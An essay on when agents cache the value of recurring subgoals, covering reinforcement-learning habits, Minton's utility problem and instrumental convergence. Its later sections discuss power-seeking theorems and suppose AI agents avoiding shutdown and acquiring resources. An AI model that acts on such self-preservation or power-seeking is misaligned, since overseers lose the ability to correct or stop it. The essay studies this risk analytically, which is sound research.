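# Recurring subgoals and the payoff from caching their value

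## The argument that useful means become stored values

An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. People sometimes come to want such things for their own sake, and some AI safety researchers suspect that artificial agents could do the same. Money is the usual example. Suppose someone always keeps two hundred dollars in an envelope at home. She first did this because of a bakery that refused cards, a power cut, and a taxi driver with a broken card reader. Now she refills the envelope when it runs low without going through those reasons, and if a friend asked what the money was for, she would need a moment to answer. The habit serves her well because cash helps with many errands she could not list in advance. But if every shop in town stopped taking cash, she might keep filling the envelope for a while.

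Mill described a stronger form of this in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, yet people often want to possess it more than they want to use it, and this desire can keep growing as the wishes money once served fade. He thought power and fame worked similarly. Their main attraction, he wrote, is "the immense aid they give to the attainment of our other wishes", so the mind associates them with everything else it wants, and this association strengthens the direct desire for them. On this account, the means that become ends are the ones with the most uses.

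Mill needed the point to defend his view that people desire only happiness, and he concluded that money had become part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica*, called this a glaring contradiction. Moore's objection is to the ethics and doesn't refute the psychological observation. Mill had no explanation for why a mind should work this way. In the modern version of the argument, the reason is that thinking takes time and effort.

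### Means, ends and the value of a state

An agent wants an end for its own sake and a means for the sake of something further. The LessWrong wiki entry *terminal vs instrumental* distinguishes the two by how the agent arrives at the preference. Someone getting into a car usually consults beliefs about what doing so will lead to, while someone who enjoys chocolate does not consult such beliefs about eating it.

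Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has exact counterparts for these ideas. Dolan and Dayan, in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), list the ingredients: states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, transitions from one state to another, and utilities, which measure the immediate worth of each state. Most of the field calls that last quantity reward. A policy is a choice of action for every state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards:

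$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r(S_0) + \gamma\, r(S_1) + \gamma^2 r(S_2) + \cdots \,\middle|\, S_0 = s \,\right]$$

Here $r(S_t)$ is the reward in the agent's state at step $t$, $\pi$ is its policy, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V_\pi$ assigns such a total to every state. A full envelope brings no reward on its own, so $r$ is zero there, but $V$ is positive because errands go better from that state. In these terms, the full envelope is a pure means because it has value without reward, whereas an end has reward.

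An agent can obtain $V$ by planning, which means working out an action's value from its expected consequences at the moment of choice. Or it can look up a cached value, a stored estimate of how good something is, without recomputing it. Psychologists and computer scientists call these model-based and model-free control, respectively. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe the trade-off between them. Looking up a cached value takes almost no time, but when the world changes, the agent has to relearn its stored values through experience. A planner that learns a road is blocked can correct that part of its model and use it to calculate new values, but planning takes more time and computation at every choice.

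### The argument in six steps

1. Fresh planning costs time and computation.
2. An agent that has stored the value of a means saves that cost each time it uses the stored value.
3. The total saving therefore grows with the number of uses.
4. Agents use convergent instrumental subgoals, the means that would help with most possible final goals, more than they use other means.
5. So agents are likelier to store the value of these subgoals than the value of other means.
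6. A stored value can go on guiding choice after the reason for it has lapsed.

People who find this argument persuasive usually add that resources, information and staying operational are therefore the means most likely to become ends. The six steps above do not establish this by themselves.

There is decent experimental evidence for the first step, at least in humans. In the standard experiment, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship has a different usual planet, which it reaches 70% of the time; otherwise it flies to the other ship's usual planet. On arrival, the player picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship lands on its unusual planet and the player gets treasure. A player who relies on cached values picks the same ship again because it led to treasure, while a player who plans switches to the other ship because it reaches that planet more often. Most people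 show a mix of the two patterns, and in an experiment that Kool and colleagues review, signs of planning nearly disappeared when players also had to hold numbers in memory.

Kool's group then built a variant of the game in which planning earns more money, and multiplied the payoffs by five on random trials. Players planned more on those trials. In the original game, where planning earns no more than caching, the higher stakes did not change how much they planned. People seem to weigh the effort of planning against the money it earns. If they simply tried harder when more money was at stake, they would probably have planned more in both games. It is unclear how far this applies to a trained neural network, because the resources needed for another step of reasoning depend on how engineers built and run the system.

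The third step holds only if other things are equal. Whether caching a value is worthwhile depends on its amortization payoff, which is the planning saved over all its uses, minus the effort of learning and checking it and the harm from being misled by it. The planning saved increases with how often the agent uses the value, but also with how hard it would be to work out the subgoal's usefulness each time. If an agent needs half a second to see that money would help, storing the value of money saves only half a second per use, and a rarer subgoal with a long, complicated justification might be better to store.

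The fourth step has a gap, because convergent subgoals may not recur in the tasks an agent actually meets. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list the usual convergent subgoals as self-improvement, preserving oneself and one's goals, and acquiring resources. The list goes back to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats their work as part of a "standard model" of the subject. Everitt and colleagues also note exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to honour contracts. Convergence is a claim about the range of goals an agent *could* have, whereas caching depends on recurrence, which means how often the same subgoal is useful across the agent's actual tasks. A chess program could play a billion games without ever having the option to buy more hardware.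 Inferring recurrence from convergence requires facts about the task distribution (the set of tasks an agent faces, with the probability of each), which the formal theory of convergence does not contain.

The fifth step also assumes that agents store the values they would benefit from storing. For this to happen, the process that shapes the agent, whether evolution, practice or gradient descent, has to favor saving computation. That is plausible when computation is scarce during learning, but much less obvious when it isn't scarce.

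*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (2014) gives the everyday example of a smoker who decides to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease. He still feels drawn to smoke when he sees the packet, because the value of smoking he cached over years does not yet reflect his new goal.

### Actions, subroutines and the value of a subgoal

The smoker has stored the value of an *action*, but the argument about convergent subgoals requires an agent to store the value of something else.

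The simplest thing to store is a habit, a learned response that a familiar context triggers largely regardless of the current value of its outcome. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the case of a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows builders have closed it. When he reaches the barrier, he thinks again and heads for another entrance.

An agent can also store a whole routine for reaching a subgoal. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a routine an option, and it specifies when to start, how to act and when to stop. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) test whether human habits have this form. On their account, practice joins actions into sequences, and a goal-directed process then chooses among the sequences much as it chooses among single actions. Someone who starts such a sequence should therefore tend to complete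 it automatically.

An agent can store the value of reaching a subgoal without storing the steps that lead to it. Kool and colleagues illustrate this with a journalist who each morning needs to find out what has happened, talk to her editor, get interviews and write a draft. Getting interviews was a good goal yesterday and will be again today, so she doesn't need to work out its value again. But the steps that get her an interview with a president are useless for reaching a political dissident, so she still has to plan how to get each interview.

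Her case shows why it might be better to store a subgoal's value when the subgoal recurs in *varied* settings. A stored action helps only when the same setting returns, and if the door, the city and the interviewee change daily, almost no action is reusable often enough to be worth storing. A subroutine works in more settings but still fails when the route changes. The subgoal's stored value remains useful through all these changes, provided that reaching the subgoal keeps helping. Resources and information, for example, are useful in many tasks, even though the ways of getting them differ from one task to the next.

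In a 2015 experiment that Kool and colleagues describe, Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris looked for this kind of storage in people. Players chose among four actions. Actions 1 and 3 both usually led to a blue state, so choosing either one showed that the player's goal was blue. Occasionally the game sent the player to an unrelated green state instead, where a reward might follow. When players got a green reward after action 1, they became more likely to choose action 3 as well as action 1, because they had credited the reward to the goal of reaching blue. If they had stored only the value of actions, the reward should have affected only their choice of action 1. A careful planner would have ignored the green reward, because it had no bearing on where either action usually led.

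However, the stored goal values that Kool and colleagues propose are specific to a situation, so the agent in effect asks which goals have been rewarding in similar situations. Variety therefore helps only if the agent sees the varied situations as similar. If it treats every task as unique, it will have no stored values to use when the next one arrives.

Cached values and planning also work together. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) found that people in a three-step game seemed to plan a little way ahead and use cached values for the rest. Under time pressure they relied on cached values alone, although Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) still treat the interaction under pressure as an open question in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control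 under time pressure*. An agent that plans and caches at once matters for the present argument because it would use all its skill to reach the subgoal without checking whether the subgoal is still worth reaching.

### When a stored value is still only a cache

None of this yet makes the subgoal an end in itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) describes a person who pockets his car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, then takes them out again when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate. He valued the keys only because he believed they would help him get chocolate, so he stopped valuing them when that belief changed. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value in a well-built planner is purely a computational shortcut. It exists where some state B tends to lead to C however B was reached, and the planner should discard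 the cached value wherever that pattern fails. For example, a person who wants to get into his car values opening the door, but not by tearing it off with a steam shovel.

This is a serious objection to treating a cached value as something wanted for itself. But Yudkowsky also doubts that human brains keep the two apart, and he suspects that people do not store the whole history of how their values arose. The second doubt seems to me more important for the sixth step, because an agent that has lost the reason for a value cannot notice that the reason no longer holds.

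Terminalization occurs when an agent comes to pursue for its own sake something it first pursued as a means. Whether this has happened depends on what the agent does once the original reason is gone. The man with the keys adjusts at once. Another agent might need fifty unrewarded trials to relearn a stored value, and on the fifth it would still behave as if it valued the means for its own sake. An agent has made the means an end only if it knows the means no longer serves its original purpose, has had time to adjust, and still gives something up to get it.

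Persistence alone can mislead in another way because, as Mill himself pointed out, people keep doing from habit what they no longer desire. A retired clerk who still wakes at six has stored an action, whereas a miser who finds new ways of getting money when the old ones close has stored something about money. So an experimenter has to check both whether the agent finds new routes to the means and whether it keeps doing so after learning that the means has lost its use.

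*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful it can be to reward a means as if it were an end. Its example has three states: a common state with reward 0, a halfway state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent must pass through the halfway state to reach the goal, then returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time before it can move on. If M is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 1 per step. If the halfway state is mistakenly given a reward of M/20, here 5, the agent appears to earn 5 per step by staying there and still only about 1 per step by completing rounds. It therefore stays in the halfway state permanently, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst available.

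In the paper by Marklund and colleagues, the mistake arises when an AI system learns a reward function from human choices. For example, a person picks vegetables for the sake of her health, and the system concludes that she likes vegetables. This differs from an agent caching its own values, and the proof of severe failure covers only the three-state example. The researchers expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and the useful halfway state is easy to stay in. Holding resources and staying switched on seem to be halfway states of this kind.

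### Which studies can test which step

Formal models and simulations can test the first three steps, since a modeller can set how much effort planning takes and see when storing a value is worthwhile. Testing the fourth step requires counting the subgoals that recur in the tasks agents actually train on. Algorithms that search for useful subgoals can help by identifying states that many routes pass through.

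To test the fifth step, experimenters have to look inside agents that have already learned, or at least observe their choices. They can compare animals that learned to work for a token paired with one reward to animals whose token was paired with many. They can also train artificial agents on few or many tasks and see what the agents learn to seek.

Outcome devaluation is a classic test of the sixth step. The experimenter makes the reward worthless, for example by feeding a rat until it is full, and watches whether the behaviour stops. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* (2016) summarises the result: moderately trained rats adapt, but overtrained rats keep taking the same path. Repeating the same path suggests a stored action, so to test for stored subgoal value, the experimenter has to close the old path and offer a new one.

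Researchers can ask language models about their preferences directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states that led with different probabilities to two final outcomes. It tested whether a model's preferences over all four states fitted a value function with reward only at the end. The fit was closer in more capable models, which suggests that they value some states as means. To learn whether a model still values a starting state that no longer leads to the outcome, an experimenter would have to break the link between them, tell the model, and ask again.

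## When storing a subgoal's value pays

Suppose a warehouse robot keeps deciding where to go next, and a charged battery matters for some of those decisions. The robot could work out each time what a charge would let it do, or it could store the value of being charged and look it up. A simple formula gives the amortization payoff of storing it:

$$G = N f\,(P - eL) - N m - K$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions and $f$ is the share of them in which the subgoal applies, so $f$ measures recurrence. $P$ is the planning the robot saves per use. The error rate $e$ is the share of uses in which the stored value leads to a worse choice than planning would have, and $L$ is the average loss when that happens. The robot also spends $m$ at every decision checking whether its store holds anything relevant, and $K$ once to learn the value. These quantities need a common unit, for example seconds of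 computing time, so someone has to decide how many seconds to count for a wasted trip to the charger.

The robot uses the stored value $Nf$ times, and each use is worth $P - eL$ on average. Suppose $N = 1000$, $P = 10$, $e = 0.02$, $L = 20$, $m = 0.1$ and $K = 50$. Each use is then worth 10 − 0.4 = 9.6. If a charge matters in 40% of decisions, the 400 uses are worth 3,840. Subtracting 100 for checking and 50 for learning leaves a gain of 3,690. If a charge matters in only 1% of decisions, the ten uses are worth 96, and subtracting the same 150 leaves a loss of 54.

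Setting $G$ to zero gives the share at which storing breaks even:

$$f^{*} = \frac{m + K/N}{P - eL}$$

With these numbers $f^{*}$ is 0.15/9.6, or about 0.016. A longer working life lowers the threshold, because the robot spreads the effort of learning over more decisions, but the threshold never falls below $m/(P - eL)$, which is about 0.0104. At $f = 0.01$ the robot would lose no matter how long it worked. Over a million decisions it would use the value 10,000 times and still end up 4,050 behind. The third step of the argument, that savings grow with the number of uses, therefore needs a qualification. When the agent has to check at every decision, the share of decisions in which the subgoal applies matters more than the number of uses.

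A high share doesn't guarantee a gain either. Suppose the robot works in two buildings, and in one of them a trip to the charger usually makes it miss the next job. If this raises $e$ to 0.5, the average loss from error equals what the stored value saves. The gain is then −150 at $f = 0.4$ and at any other $f$. If the error rate were higher, each extra use would lower the gain.

If the robot can tell the buildings apart, it can fix this by storing one value for each. If each value is again wrong only 2% of the time, the two together gain 3,540. But if the robot splits the same 400 uses among 50 stored values, one for every corridor and shift, it has to learn and check all 50 and loses 3,660. How finely an agent should divide up situations depends on how much the subgoal's value varies between them.

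The planning saved per use matters just as much as how often the subgoal applies. If a subgoal applies in only 5% of decisions but saves 100 units of planning each time, storing its value gains 4,830 units, more than storing the battery's value gained at 40%. If a charge were so obviously useful that looking up its value saved only 0.5 units, storing that value would lose 110 units even at 40%. Planning effort is also central to some theories of how people choose subgoals.

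The formula assumes that the planner makes no mistakes. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead does make them, so $e$ should then count only the *extra* mistakes that come from using the store. The formula also uses averages, so a single very serious error can outweigh many small savings.

### Macro-operators

Researchers met this trade-off in the 1980s, when they tried to speed up planning programs by having the programs learn from problems they had already solved. A planning program searches for a sequence of moves, called operators, that leads from an initial state to a goal. If the program has $b$ moves to choose from at each step and the solution takes $d$ steps, an unguided search examines about $b^d$ states, so the work grows quickly as solutions get longer (Francis and Ram, *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, 1994).

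One remedy is to store a macro-operator, a fixed sequence of moves that the program can treat as a single move. *Macro-Operators* (1985) recommends this for problems like Rubik's Cube, where a solver cannot place pieces one at a time without disturbing those already in place. A macro can disturb those pieces and restore them by the end of the sequence.

A macro shortens the path but adds an option at every step. Suppose a program has four moves and needs six steps, so it examines about $4^6$ = 4,096 states. A macro that replaces three of those steps with one cuts the path to four steps and raises the number of options to five, so the program examines $5^4$ = 625 states. On a problem where the macro doesn't help, the program examines $5^6$ = 15,625 states, nearly four times as many as without the macro. With these numbers, the macro has to help on about 77% of problems to reduce the average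 search. The robot's stored value had to help on only 1.6%, because the robot could dismiss an irrelevant entry quickly, whereas the program has to search through the consequences of an irrelevant macro.

This is why Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* (1998), insist that a program be selective about the macros it learns and uses. For a problem solver with basic operators $O$, *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm* defines the utility of a set of macros $M$ as

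$$U(M) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\left[\,\text{SearchCost}(p, O) - \text{SearchCost}(p, O \cup M)\,\right]$$

where $p$ is a problem and $D$ is the task distribution. The same macros can therefore have positive utility on one distribution and negative utility on another.

### Minton and the utility problem

*Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (Minton, 1985) describes MORRIS, Steven Minton's early problem solver, which selectively saved fragments of plans that it used often or that helped with difficult subproblems. In the formula above, these fragments have a high $f$ or a high $P$. Even so, according to Holder (1990), Minton found that performance got worse as the number of rules became large, which he called the utility problem. Francis and Ram date the discovery to his next system, PRODIGY, which he described in a 1988 book.

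PRODIGY worked backwards from goals to subgoals, choosing at each point which goal to pursue and which operator to use. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991) explains that after attempting a problem, PRODIGY picked out choices that had succeeded or failed and used domain knowledge to prove why. It then turned the proof into a control rule for selecting, rejecting or preferring an option in similar situations. Researchers call this explanation-based learning, because the program generalizes from an explanation of a single example.

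A control rule is closer to a cached value than a macro is, because it stores a judgement about which option is better, sometimes about which goal to pursue next, instead of a sequence of moves. The program still has to search for the rest of the solution.

Minton's innovation was to keep an account of what each rule cost. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, had stated the principle that the accumulated benefits of applying a rule must exceed the accumulated costs of testing whether it applies. Most earlier systems of this type did not check this, as Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, points out. A set of lecture notes, University of Minnesota Duluth's *Explanation-Based Learning*, gives his formula:

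$$\text{Utility} = (\text{AvgSav} \times \text{ApplFreq}) - \text{AvgMatchCost}$$

AvgSav is the time saved when the program uses the rule. ApplFreq is the probability that the rule succeeds when the program tests its conditions, and AvgMatchCost is the time taken to test them. PRODIGY discarded any rule whose utility was negative.

These terms correspond to $P$, $f$ and $m$. For the robot whose battery matters in 1% of decisions, Minton's formula gives 10 × 0.01 − 0.1 = 0, so storing the value breaks even. The longer formula gave a loss of 54, of which 50 came from learning the value and 4 from errors. Ignoring the effort of learning makes sense once a rule exists, because deleting the rule cannot recover that effort. Ignoring errors was reasonable for PRODIGY because its rules followed logically from a correct and complete theory of the domain, but an agent that learns values from experience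 has no proof that they are correct.

Even a logically correct rule can lead to a worse solution. In *On the Masking Effect*, Tambe and Rosenbloom describe problem solvers that use stored knowledge to find a solution and so miss a better one they would have found without it. Minton's formula measures time, so such a rule would still count as a saving. In the longer formula, the difference in quality belongs in $eL$.

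Zito-Wolf gives the results for three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times faster, almost as fast as with hand-written rules. In two of the three domains, it also did better than a system that learned macros.

Zito-Wolf had reservations. Rules that remove options at every step should save exponentially more as problems get bigger, but Minton's data did not clearly show this. Bad rules could also make it harder to measure what each rule saved, because they were credited with some of the savings from good rules. And PRODIGY learned overly specific rules from long or complicated examples.

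Etzioni and Minton (1992), in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, later found that this kind of learning often produced overly specific rules, because the rules retained irrelevant features of the examples they came from. Such a rule can be correct but apply too rarely to save more work than it adds, like the robot's separate value for each corridor and shift.

### How a growing store slows a solver down

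Francis and Ram work out when the utility problem must appear. In their model, a program with no rules examines $C$ states at a cost of $R_o$ each. Control rules cut the number of states to $C'$, but the program now has to check its rules at each one, at an extra cost of $R_c$. It ends up slower than it began when

$$(C - C')\,R_o < C' R_c$$

The work that stored rules can save is limited, because no rule can make a solution shorter than the path to the goal. If the program checks its rules one after another, the work of checking them keeps rising as it adds more. Suppose rules cut a search from 1,000 states to 100, examining a state takes 1 unit of work, and checking a rule takes 0.05. The rules save 900 units, but checking each rule at all 100 states takes 5, so with more than 180 rules the program does more work than it would with none.

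Francis and Ram compare this with case-based reasoning, in which a program finds a similar past problem and adapts the old solution. Such a program searches its memory once per problem instead of once per state. In the example just given, if adaptation steps took as little computation as ordinary ones, it could store up to 18,000 cases before searching memory took as much computation as the cases saved. An agent has the same advantage if it looks up which subgoal is worth pursuing at the start of a task and then plans how to reach it.

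In practice the slowdown can begin early. In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry had a program keep every rule it learned, and they measured how much matching work it then needed on a set of test problems. In a small sentence-parsing domain, this work was least after the fourth of 18 training problems and then rose steadily. They attribute the early reduction to rules for goals that were common in the problem distribution, and think later rules mostly reflected chance patterns in the training problems.

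One of their comparisons was between uniform and varied tasks. When every problem was to build a tower two blocks high, the program learned what it needed from the first example, and the amount of work it did then stayed level. When the problems also included towers of three and four blocks, rules learned from the harder problems interfered with solving the easier ones, and the amount of work eventually rose.

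A large store need not be slow, though. Kim and Rosenbloom noted in 1996 that earlier researchers had built systems that used over a million learned rules efficiently. Kim and Rosenbloom instead studied slowdown caused by single rules that take a lot of computation to check. Without learning, their program took an average of 0.46 seconds to find short paths on a grid. With ordinary learned rules it took 1.42 seconds, because each rule turned a structured piece of reasoning into one long list of conditions, and the program had to consider thousands of partial matches. When the rules preserved the structure of the original reasoning, the time fell to 0.34 seconds. So $m$ depends heavily on engineering, and results from these programs provide little evidence about the resources a neural network needs to store one more value.

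### Choosing what to keep

Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, faulted PRODIGY for estimating a rule's savings from a single example and for treating rules as independent. As a result, PRODIGY could be up to ten times slower than a planner with no rules.

While solving a problem, their own system, COMPOSER, recorded which parts of the search each candidate rule would have avoided and how much work it took to check the rule, but did not yet act on the rule. It adopted a rule only when the evidence from many problems passed a statistical test. After each adoption, it discarded its statistics on the remaining candidates, because adding a rule changes how much every other rule can save.

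An agent that has stored the value of money may gain little by also storing the value of credit, since the two often help with the same things. If so, an agent need not store a separate value for every convergent subgoal.

Gratch and DeJong tested COMPOSER in three domains, with 100 training problems in each, and it did better than every rival method in all of them. In one domain it adopted no rules, apparently because none of the available ones helped. COMPOSER had to spend effort checking candidate rules before it could benefit from them, and such effort counts against the benefit of storing a value. Their version of PALO, a method with stricter statistical guarantees, adopted no rules within the 100 training problems.

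Another approach was to predict a rule's usefulness from its structure. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* argues that PRODIGY succeeded where it could find nonrecursive explanations of its own problem solving. An explanation is recursive if it relies on another instance of the thing it explains, as when a tower of blocks is stable because the smaller tower beneath its top block is stable. In its strong form, the idea implied that rules from nonrecursive explanations would help on any distribution of problems. Gratch and DeJong tested a program that kept all such rules and no others, and it performed worst in all three domains. The best rules came from nonrecursive explanations, but so did many harmful ones.

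Convergence is also a structural property, so it might likewise pick out good candidates for storage while leaving open which of them pay.

Finkelstein and Markovitch adopt a broader scheme, in which a learning program can be selective about five things: which problems it trains on, which parts of its experience it attends to, what it adds to its store, what it deletes, and which stored items it uses on a given problem. They found that the most successful existing macro-learning systems were those with sophisticated filters.

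### A model of when to stop and think

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray modelled how an animal or a person decides whether deliberating is worth the time. Their agent has a cached value for each action and an estimate of how uncertain that value is. It can act on its cached values at once or spend time $\tau$ planning. It earns nothing while it plans, so it gives up a reward of $\bar{R}\tau$, where $\bar{R}$ is its average reward per unit of time. It plans when the expected benefit of learning an action's true value is greater than the reward it gives up.

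The benefit depends on whether the new information could change the choice. Suppose the best action has a cached value of 10 and the alternative has a cached value of 8. If planning reveals that the alternative is really worth 9, the agent does the same thing as before. If it turns out to be worth 13, the agent switches and gains 3. The expected benefit averages these gains over the alternative's possible true values $q$:

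$$\text{VPI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; q - 10)\right]$$

Suppose the agent's uncertainty about $q$ follows a bell curve centered on 8. The value of perfect information (VPI) is about 0.79 if the standard deviation is 4, and less than 0.01 if it is 1. If planning takes two seconds and the agent normally earns 0.1 per second, it gives up 0.2 by planning, so it plans in the first case and uses its cached values in the second.

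Each repetition narrows the uncertainty, so frequent choices should become habitual, but only if their rewards are stable. When rewards keep drifting, old experience becomes less informative, the uncertainty stays wide, and the agent keeps planning however often it has faced the choice. Raising $e$ in the break-even formula gives the same result.

In the model, even a well-practised agent still plans when its options have similar cached values. If the two values are 10 and 9.9, for example, the VPI is about 0.35 even with a standard deviation of 1. Keramati and his colleagues used this to explain why rats that have pressed a single lever for a long time often keep pressing after the food loses its value, while rats choosing between two levers with similarly valued foods continue to adjust.

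Higher average rewards make planning less attractive in this model, because the agent forgoes more reward for each second it spends thinking. At an average reward of 0.5 per second, the agent would forgo a reward of 1 by planning for two seconds, and even the inexperienced agent would act on its cached values. In the treasure game with random high-stakes trials, people planned more when the stakes were high. This is compatible with the model because multiplying the rewards on one trial by five also multiplies the benefit of choosing well on that trial by five, while the average reward rate rises by less.

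The model assumes that planning always reveals the true value and that the agent can estimate the benefit of planning without extra computation. A more serious limitation here is that it stores the values of actions rather than subgoals, so the robot's options in an unfamiliar building would count as new and highly uncertain, even if the robot knew well that being charged was useful.

Neither this model nor the planning programs can produce terminalization, because their designers fix the goal and stored knowledge only changes how the agent pursues it. PRODIGY could also delete a rule that no longer saved time overall, since it tracked how much time each rule used and saved. An ordinary neural network keeps no such explicit record. Further training can weaken a stored value that reduces the network's reward, but only if the training tasks include situations where that value misleads the network.

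## Whether convergent subgoals are the ones that recur in training

A coding agent that practises on ten thousand exercises may open files a hundred thousand times. It may never get a chance to stop someone from switching it off, because each exercise ends when the agent submits its answer or runs out of time. Yet staying switched on, the subgoal that worries researchers, would help with almost any goal the agent could have, while opening files, which doesn't worry them, would help with far fewer.

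Whether it pays to store a subgoal's value depends largely on its recurrence, $f$. Arguments for convergence concern a different share, here called $C$:

$$C(x) = \Pr_{u \sim \mathcal{G}}\left[\,x \text{ helps with goal } u\,\right] \qquad f(x) = \Pr_{d \sim D}\left[\,x \text{ helps in decision } d\,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a distribution over possible goals, and $D$ is the distribution of decisions the agent faces in training. A means can help in a decision only if the agent can use it then.

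The two shares are related because an agent that trains on many tasks pursues many goals, one after another. If the tasks were a fair sample of possible goals, and every decision gave the agent a chance to use $x$, then $f$ would equal $C$. Either condition can fail. Suppose money would help with 90% of goals, but only 2% of decisions in training let the agent earn it. If those decisions are otherwise typical, $f$ is about $0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.018$.

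### Counting goals on a small tree

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that are present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that achieving some subgoals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving.

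Bostrom disliked the word "drive", because people file tax returns without feeling any drive to do so. Filing taxes is highly convergent, since it prevents trouble that would interfere with most other plans, but it recurs only about once a year. His phrase "a wide range of situations" covers situations an agent *could* be in, whether or not it ever trained in them, so it doesn't imply recurrence.

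Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce it to three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can choose between an apple and a cherry. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him in some order. There are six possible orders:

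| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six rows. The proof that works for larger environments relies on swapping values. In any row where left is best, exchanging the values of the ghost and the cherry makes right best, and no two rows turn into the same row. So right must be best in at least as many rows as left. Exchanging the ghost with the apple gives a second, separate set of rows where right is best, which is why the ratio here is two to one.

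Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments with finitely many states. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after a second action, and the agent can reach these futures only through these two actions. Then for *any* reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favor the first action as favor the second. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid it under most shufflings.

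They also define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions $R$, of how well the agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\,V^{*}_{R}(s) - R(s)\,\right]$$

$V^{*}_{R}(s)$ is the value of state $s$ when the agent acts as well as possible. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being there, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite when the agent gives distant rewards heavy weight. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the ghost ending has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The fork with the apple and the cherry has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

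A state's power is its average value over goals the agent might have had. A trained agent stores estimates for the rewards it actually received, so a state can have high power and still have no stored value.

Turner and colleagues mention two relevant limits. Counting shufflings treats them all as equally likely, although designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The proofs also cover only agents that act optimally, which trained agents rarely do in complicated environments.

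### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings can switch its choice from the first set to the second. Suppose Pac-Man's procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends him toward the ghost only when the number is 1. The procedure isn't optimizing anything, but Pac-Man survives under five of its six settings. A procedure that always sends him toward the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does. If $n$ rearrangements each switch the choice, and the settings they produce don't overlap, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

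Their longer example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and swords in a temple full of traps. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more final screens than one who stays, so leaving is optimal under most ways of rewarding the final screen. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explored too poorly to get out of the first room, so rewards elsewhere in the temple could not affect what it learned. Leaving the room was a strongly convergent subgoal, but its recurrence in DQN's training was zero.

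Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, partly because they explore more. Better exploration should also make the subgoals that recur in training match the convergent ones more closely, since an agent that tries more things finds more of the means its environment offers. Exploration can't help where the environment lacks the means, as with the chess program that never has a chance to buy hardware.

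### What the critics dispute

Many philosophers accept that power would be useful for most goals but doubt that most agents would therefore pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly says that becoming a billionaire would be useful to him but would take more time than he thinks the money is worth. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the picture of an agent with one overriding goal, which it contrasts with a plurality of values. An agent with many goals has more reasons to avoid extreme means, but it also has more uses for ordinary means, so storing their value could be more worthwhile.

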